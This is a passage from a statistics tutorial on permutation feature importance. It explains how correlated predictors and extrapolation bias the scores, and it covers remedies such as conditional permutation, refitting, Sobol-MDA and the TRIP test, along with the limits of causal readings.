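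*Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (2025) proposes a less demanding solution for importance computed by shuffling a predictor only among similar rows. It widens the interval by a constant divided by $\sqrt{n}$ so that the width doesn't collapse at zero importance. It also offers a Wilcoxon test, which uses the ranks of the rows' loss differences. The analyst chooses the constant, and a large one makes weak predictors harder to detect.

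Researchers are still studying how well intervals for related measures cover the true value when it is zero. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) simulated 500 rows with three useful features and two null ones. The 95% intervals covered the true value in 96% to 98% of runs for the useful features and in 86% to 100% for the null ones, depending on the settings. With only 50 runs per setting, it is hard to tell whether coverage is really worse for the null features.

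Any of these tests will produce false positives when applied to many predictors. At the 5% level, 50 null predictors give 2.5 false positives on average. Burk and colleagues suggest controlling the false discovery rate (the expected share of null predictors among those declared important) in exploratory work, and the stricter family-wise error rate (the chance of even one false positive) in confirmatory work.

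In *Testing Conditional Independence in Supervised Learning Algorithms*, Watson and Wright (2019) distinguish two meanings of "no importance". The marginal hypothesis is that the predictor is independent of the outcome and of all the other predictors. The conditional hypothesis is that it adds no information about the outcome once the others are known. A predictor can violate the marginal hypothesis just by being correlated with a useful one. To test the conditional hypothesis, they replace the predictor with a "knockoff", an artificial copy that keeps its correlations with the other predictors but has no further connection to the outcome. They then compare the model's loss on the real and artificial rows, without refitting.

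Burk and colleagues simulated 5,000 rows in which only $x_1$ and $x_3$ affect the outcome, while $x_2$ has a correlation of 0.8 with $x_1$. Permutation importance with XGBoost, 10 subsamples and the Nadeau–Bengio correction gave $x_2$ a p-value of 0.004, even though its score was under a thousandth of the score of $x_1$. The knockoff test gave $x_2$ a p-value of 0.11, but it used a random forest, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, the p-value of 0.004 was computed on held-out rows with a corrected variance, so neither precaution prevents a predictor with no effect from looking relevant when it is correlated with one that has an effect.

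## What held-out data does not correct

Held-out rows remove the part of a score that comes from memorised noise, but they can't correct errors that come from the shuffle. Shuffling a correlated predictor breaks its link with the other predictors as well as with the outcome, and the score includes both effects.

### Two correlated predictors

Suppose a least-squares model has two standardised predictors with correlation $\rho = 0.9$, 100 training rows and a noise variance of 25. The first predictor, $x_1$, has a true coefficient of zero. The numbers below come from a new large-sample calculation, which ignores corrections of a few per cent.

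If the predictors were independent, each estimated coefficient would have a variance of 25/100 = 0.25. Because they are correlated, few rows have very different values of $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the variance rises to $0.25/(1-\rho^2) = 0.25/0.19 = 1.32$. The training score is $2\hat\beta_1^2$, as before, so it averages 2.63.

On held-out rows, the formula for independent predictors gains a second term:

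$$\text{expected held-out score} = 2\hat\beta_1\beta_1 + 2\rho\,\hat\beta_1(\beta_2 - \hat\beta_2).$$

For this predictor the first term is zero. The second isn't, because the errors in the two coefficients tend to have opposite signs. When $\hat\beta_1$ comes out too high, $\hat\beta_2$ comes out too low to compensate. Over many refits, the second term averages

$$\frac{2\rho^2\sigma^2}{n(1-\rho^2)} = 2.13.$$

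Using held-out rows lowers the score by only 0.50, from 2.63 to 2.13. That 0.50 is $2\sigma^2/n$, the same inflation as for uncorrelated predictors. The coefficient of $x_2$ doesn't affect the result, so $x_1$ scores 2.13 on average even if neither predictor has any relation to the outcome.

Suppose both true coefficients are zero and the estimates are 1.1 and −1.0. For a row in which both predictors equal 2, the model predicts 2.2 − 2.0 = 0.2, which is nearly right. If the shuffle replaces $x_1$ with −1, the prediction becomes −3.1. The errors in the two coefficients nearly cancel on real rows but not after the shuffle. The expected held-out score for this fit is 1.98.

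Repeating the split doesn't help, because every split has the same bias. More data does help a linear model of the correct form, and with 10,000 rows the score falls to about 0.02.

Molnar and colleagues give a general formula for this bias under squared error. If the predictions are right on average over training sets, then

$$\text{average score} - \text{population importance} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}\,\hat f(X_{(j)})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}\,\hat f(X)\big],$$

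where each variance describes how much the prediction for one row changes between refits. In the example, the variance averages 0.75 on intact rows (three coefficients at 0.25 each) and 2.88 on shuffled rows. The difference is again 2.13. With independent predictors, the two variances are equal and the bias disappears.

Correlation also changes what a correct score means. If both true coefficients are 1 and the model has learned them perfectly, the permutation importance of $x_1$ is 2. If the analyst drops $x_1$ and refits, the error rises by only 0.19, because $x_2$ carries most of the same information. Both numbers are correct, but the two measures can rank predictors differently. A third predictor that is independent of the other two and has a coefficient of 0.6 has a permutation importance of 0.72, well below the 2 for $x_1$. Dropping it and refitting raises the error by 0.36, almost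 twice as much as dropping $x_1$, so an analyst who removes the predictor with the lowest permutation importance would increase the error more than by removing $x_1$.

### What the score converges to

Bénard and colleagues showed that when the predictors in a random forest depend on each other, the train/test and tree-by-tree scores converge to a sum of three parts as the sample size grows. The last column gives each part for $x_1$ when both coefficients are 1.

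| Part | Meaning | Value for $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Removal importance | Variance that the model no longer explains once the predictor is gone | 0.19 |
| Marginal part | Variance the predictor would explain if it were independent of the others | 1.00 |
| Shift | Squared change in the average prediction for rows with given values of the other predictors | 0.81 |
| Total | | 2.00 |

The shift is the least familiar of these. Among rows with $x_2 = 1$, the average of $x_1$ is 0.9, so the average prediction is 1.9. Shuffling $x_1$ changes these averages to 0 and 1.0. For any $x_2$, the average prediction differs by $0.9x_2$, whose square averages 0.81. Bénard and colleagues find no clear interpretation for this part. It is zero when the predictors are independent and grows with dependence, especially if the predictors also interact.

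The forest-level score of randomForestSRC converges to the sum of the first and third parts only, which is 1.00 in this example. The two packages' scores therefore still differ by a factor of two here, but this isn't guaranteed when the predictors both depend on each other and interact.

Whether the extra parts matter depends on the purpose. An analyst who wants a small set of predictors that predicts well needs only the removal importance, because one of two near-duplicates is enough. An analyst who wants to list every influential predictor for experts to study should keep both. Bénard and colleagues consider permutation importance quite relevant to the second purpose when the true relation is additive, because it doesn't penalise a predictor for being correlated with others.

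### Predictions where there are no data

The limit above assumes that every combination of predictor values can occur, which is often false in real data. Khan and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts salary from age and years of experience. Shuffling experience can replace a 40-year-old's 20 years with the 45 years of a 70-year-old. No training row resembles that combination, so the prediction depends on how the model extrapolates. A tree-based model will probably return something like the average salary of 40-year-olds or of people with 45 years of experience.

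*Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026) reports permutation scores from a held-out test set, but shuffling still produces rows with inconsistent values. These telescopes detect gamma rays by the flashes of light they cause in the atmosphere. One predictor, the density, is the logarithm of a flash's size divided by the product of its width and length, and those three measurements are often predictors too. Shuffling the density leaves rows whose density doesn't match their size, width and length.

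Hooker and Mentch showed how extrapolation makes a useless predictor look important. They generated 200 rows with two predictors between 0 and 1 that had a correlation of 0.9. The outcome was $x_1$ plus a little noise, so $x_2$ had no effect. They fitted a random forest and repeated this 100 times. Within the band of real data, the forest's predictions depended almost entirely on $x_1$, but in the two empty corners, where one predictor is high and the other low, they depended on both.

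This happens because a tree predicts the average outcome of the training rows in a leaf, so a leaf that covers an empty corner must extend to some training rows elsewhere. These can be rows with similar $x_1$ or rows with similar $x_2$. For example, if a row has both values at 0.1 and permutation changes its $x_2$ to 0.9, the correct prediction is still 0.1. If a quarter of the trees use rows where both predictors are near 0.9, the forest predicts about 0.3. The squared error rises by 0.04, which is 16 times the noise variance in this experiment.

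In a larger experiment, Hooker and Mentch used ten predictors and 2,000 rows, with a correlation of 0.9 between $x_1$ and $x_2$ only. Random forests and neural networks ranked those two above three independent predictors with the same coefficient, and often above one whose coefficient was 20% larger. Linear models ranked the predictors correctly. As Hooker and Mentch added rows, weak correlations stopped distorting the ranking, but strong ones still distorted it at 5,000 rows. Out-of-bag scores were particularly prone to this distortion at small sample sizes, so scoring trees on rows they hadn't trained on did not prevent it.

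Neural networks went wrong in a different way, with predictions in the empty corners that varied a great deal from one fit to the next. This is the extra variance in the formula from Molnar and colleagues. Forests varied less, but their predictions there were consistently wrong. The formula doesn't cover that error because it assumes predictions are right on average, even for shuffled rows. Molnar and colleagues call this assumption critical or even unreasonable outside the data, where there are no training outcomes to correct the model.

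### Scores that are too high or too low

Khan and colleagues (2025) measured these errors on held-out rows. As before, $X_1$, which acts through an interaction, and $X_5$, which doesn't, both have a population importance of 8. In one scenario, $X_1$ and $X_5$ have a correlation of 0.9. In another, $X_1$ depends on five other predictors. The table gives the average XGBoost scores.

| Training rows | $X_5$, correlated with $X_1$ | $X_1$, correlated with $X_5$ | $X_1$, dependent on five predictors |
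|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.14 | 1.80 | 1.26 |
| 5,000 | 9.66 | 2.27 | 1.41 |
| 10,000 | 9.16 | 3.21 | 1.81 |
| 50,000 | 8.15 | 5.55 | 2.84 |

With independent predictors, the score of $X_1$ reached 7.90 at 50,000 rows. The null predictors still scored about zero in both correlated scenarios because they were independent of everything else.

The paper's bias-variance decomposition explains why correlation pushed one score up and the other down. XGBoost predicts worse on shuffled rows than on intact ones, which raises the permuted error and so the score. For $X_5$ at 5,000 rows, the squared bias was 3.01 on shuffled rows and 1.00 on intact ones, and the variance was 2.23 and 1.98, respectively. These differences add 2.26 to the score. The term $\delta_j$, the shortfall of a model that responds too little to a predictor, lowers it by 0.58. The resulting score is 9.68, close to the 9.66 in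 the table.

For $X_1$ in the last column, the extra error at 50,000 rows adds 2.58, but $\delta_j$ subtracts 7.74. The other five predictors give the trees most of the information in $X_1$, so their predictions hardly change when $X_1$ alone changes. The oracle regression, which has the correct terms, had almost no bias in any scenario because its formula also holds where there are no data.

A table of pairwise correlations can miss this problem. In the last scenario, no single predictor has a correlation above 0.5 with $X_1$, yet together the others account for 93% of its variance. Khan and colleagues recommend checking that share directly, by fitting a model that predicts the predictor from all the others and computing

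$$R_j^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X_j \mid \text{the other predictors})}{\mathrm{Var}(X_j)}.$$

A value near 1 is a reason to avoid marginal permutation. The check needs held-out rows, because a flexible model will predict $X_j$ better on the rows it was fitted to than on new ones.

### Permuting among similar rows

The remedies replace the marginal shuffle with a comparison closer to the real data. In the two-predictor example with 100 rows and a noise variance of 25, they give the following scores for $x_1$. The last column assumes that both coefficients are 1 and the model has learned them exactly.

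| Measure | Coefficient 0, training rows | Coefficient 0, held-out rows | Coefficient 1, perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal permutation | 2.63 | 2.13 | 2.00 |
| Conditional permutation | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| Dropping and refitting | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.19 |

Conditional permutation shuffles a predictor's values only among rows that match on the other predictors. Exact matches are rare, so Khan and colleagues shuffle residuals instead.

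1. On the training rows, fit the main model, and fit a second model that predicts $X_j$ from the other predictors.
2. On the held-out rows, subtract the second model's prediction from each value of $X_j$. The remainder is the part that the other predictors don't explain.
3. Shuffle the remainders and add them back to the predictions.
4. Score the main model on the altered rows and subtract its baseline error.

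In each of the first two rows of the table, the null predictor's score is 0.50 lower on held-out data. Conditional permutation removes the error caused by correlation, and held-out data removes the memorised noise, so an analyst needs both. The second model's remainders also need to be computed on held-out data. If that model reproduced every training value of $X_j$, all the remainders on the training rows would be zero, the shuffle would change nothing, and every predictor would score zero.

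Molnar and colleagues prove that the conditional score has no bias under squared error if the model's predictions are right on average. Khan and colleagues tested it with XGBoost on three versions of their simulation.

| $R^2$ of $X_1$ given the others | True marginal importance | True conditional importance | Conditional score, 1,000 rows | Conditional score, 50,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 15.45 | 8.00 | 3.71 | 7.99 |
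| 0.78 | 9.45 | 2.06 | 0.68 | 1.97 |
| 0.93 | 8.00 | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.42 |

The scores approach the true conditional importance, though slowly under strong dependence, and this is much smaller than the marginal importance. For a predictor with a linear effect and remainders of constant variance, the conditional importance is the marginal importance times $1 - R_j^2$. Dividing the conditional importance by $1 - R_j^2$ therefore recovers the marginal value without extrapolation. In the two-predictor example, this gives 0.38/0.19 = 2. Khan and colleagues found this adjusted score more accurate than marginal permutation, but it assumes a linear effect.

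Shuffling remainders can still produce unrealistic rows. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) used two predictors between 0 and 1 with a correlation of 0.95, and some of the new points fell outside that range. For example, a predicted value of 0.97 plus a remainder of 0.08 gives 1.05. Their fix converts each column to normal scores by rank, shuffles the remainders on that scale and converts back, so no value can leave the observed range. They prove that the new rows have the same distribution as the old ones if the dependence follows a Gaussian copula, meaning that the columns are jointly normal once each is on the normal scale.

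The method also assumes that the remainders are independent of the other predictors. According to *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025), this holds for independent or jointly normal predictors but is restrictive in general. The alternative is to group rows by their other predictors and shuffle within each group. With many correlated predictors, the groups have to be wide to contain enough rows, and substantial extrapolation can then remain, according to *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025). Knockoffs, the artificial copies described earlier, are another option, but Watson and Wright cite a proof that no efficient method can generate them for every distribution.

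Conditional scores can also be misleadingly low. If a table contains the same temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit, each column scores zero however much the outcome depends on temperature. Hooker and Mentch consider it most reliable to examine correlated predictors jointly. When both coefficients are 1, $x_1 + x_2$ has a variance of 3.8, so permuting the two columns together, with each pair of values intact, gives an importance of 7.6. Dropping both columns raises the loss by 3.8, twenty times as much as dropping either one.

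### Dropping the predictor and refitting

Dropping a predictor and refitting avoids extrapolation, because both models make predictions only for real rows. It requires one new fit per predictor, and repeating any tuning if the best settings depend on which columns are present.

Held-out rows are essential here too. Hooker and Mentch define the score as the increase in training error. As the first section showed, adding a useless column to a least-squares fit lowers the training error and raises the error on new rows. The null predictor in the table above therefore gets 0.25 on training rows and −0.25 on held-out rows. With so much noise, even a predictor with a coefficient of 1 has an expected held-out score of 0.19 − 0.25 = −0.06, because removing it loses a little information but also gets rid of a noisy coefficient.

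Another option is to shuffle the column in the training data, rather than delete it, and refit the model. The new model has the same number of columns as the old one, so the two are easier to compare, and a null predictor in the example scores about zero on held-out rows. Hooker and Mentch applied this to 14 predictors of hourly bicycle rentals. Temperature ranked high by out-of-bag permutation importance but low after refitting. They note that a screening rule based on the out-of-bag scores might have kept temperature instead of the year, which could have harmed later analysis.

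For random forests, Bénard and colleagues' Sobol-MDA avoids the refits by ignoring every split on the predictor in question. A row that reaches such a split goes down both branches, and the tree predicts the average outcome of the training rows that end up in the same set of leaves. Comparing out-of-bag errors with and without those splits estimates the removal importance. Sobol-MDA's running time doesn't depend on the number of predictors, whereas refitting time grows with the square of that number.

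### A test for extrapolation

Marginal scores take little compute, and an analyst may want to check whether they are good enough before computing anything else. *TRIP*, a 2025 paper by Aaron Foote and Danny Krizanc, offers a test of this for tree-based models.

1. Add a column of random numbers before fitting the forest.
2. Shuffle a predictor. For each row, measure the average distance to the training rows that share its leaves. A large distance means that the forest is predicting from rows unlike this one.
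3. Do the same after shuffling the random column, which is independent of everything and so causes no extrapolation of its own.
4. Compare the two distances row by row. Randomly swap the two labels within each pair many times, and count how often the average difference is more extreme than the real one. That share is the p-value.

In simulations with 500 rows, two predictors with a correlation of 0.75 got p-values of 0.0001 to 0.0002, while the median p-value for independent predictors was well above 0.5. The two correlated predictors also had a wider spread than the others, which alone could increase the distances. A later simulation, which drew all the predictors from normal distributions, is better evidence. The test again flagged a block of three predictors with correlations of 0.75, but it didn't clearly flag a block with correlations of 0.25, whose marginal scores were only slightly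 too high. It also flagged a sine and a cosine of the same angle, which depend on each other completely but have zero correlation.

Foote and Krizanc treat conditional importance as the truth when they call a marginal score inflated, so a low p-value is stronger evidence of extrapolation than of a wrong ranking. The test doesn't correct the scores, and it fails when there are many predictors because all the distances become similar. For a prostate cancer data set, they kept 630 genes and combined them into seven components, so the scores described components instead of genes. The p-values came from only 34 test rows.

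A reassuring p-value from *TRIP* does not show whether the forest has memorised noise, because the forest can memorise noise with the random column too. The importance scores still have to come from held-out or out-of-bag rows.

### Weak models and causal claims

Computing importance on held-out data doesn't show whether a score near zero comes from a useless predictor or from a model that never learned a real effect, since nobody knows the lowest error any model could reach. Comparing the held-out errors of several kinds of model helps. If boosted trees have clearly lower error than a linear regression, the regression has missed something, and its low importance scores are not very reliable. Similar errors don't rule out a missed effect, because both models may have missed the same one.

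Khan and colleagues interpret the population importance as an average of squared causal effects. This interpretation requires that no unmeasured factors influence both the predictor and the outcome, and that every value of the predictor is possible for every combination of the other predictors. If a share $p$ of people receive a treatment that changes everyone's outcome by $\tau$, the treatment's importance is $2p(1-p)\tau^2$. With half the people treated and an effect of 3, it is 4.5. Because the effect is squared, the importance would be the same if the treatment did harm by the same amount.

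When $R_j^2$ is close to 1, some values of the predictor rarely occur with some values of the others, which undermines the causal reading as well as the estimate. An unmeasured factor can invalidate the causal reading without being detectable in the data. Suppose a treatment has no effect, but doctors give it to 80% of severely ill patients and 20% of the others. Half of the patients are severely ill, which adds 4 to their outcome, and nobody recorded severity. Treated patients then have outcomes 2.4 higher on average, and the treatment has a population importance of 2 × 0.25 × 2.4² = 2.88. Doctors assigned treatment to the held-out patients in the same way, so every split gives about the same score. If a trial had assigned the treatment at random, its population importance would be zero.
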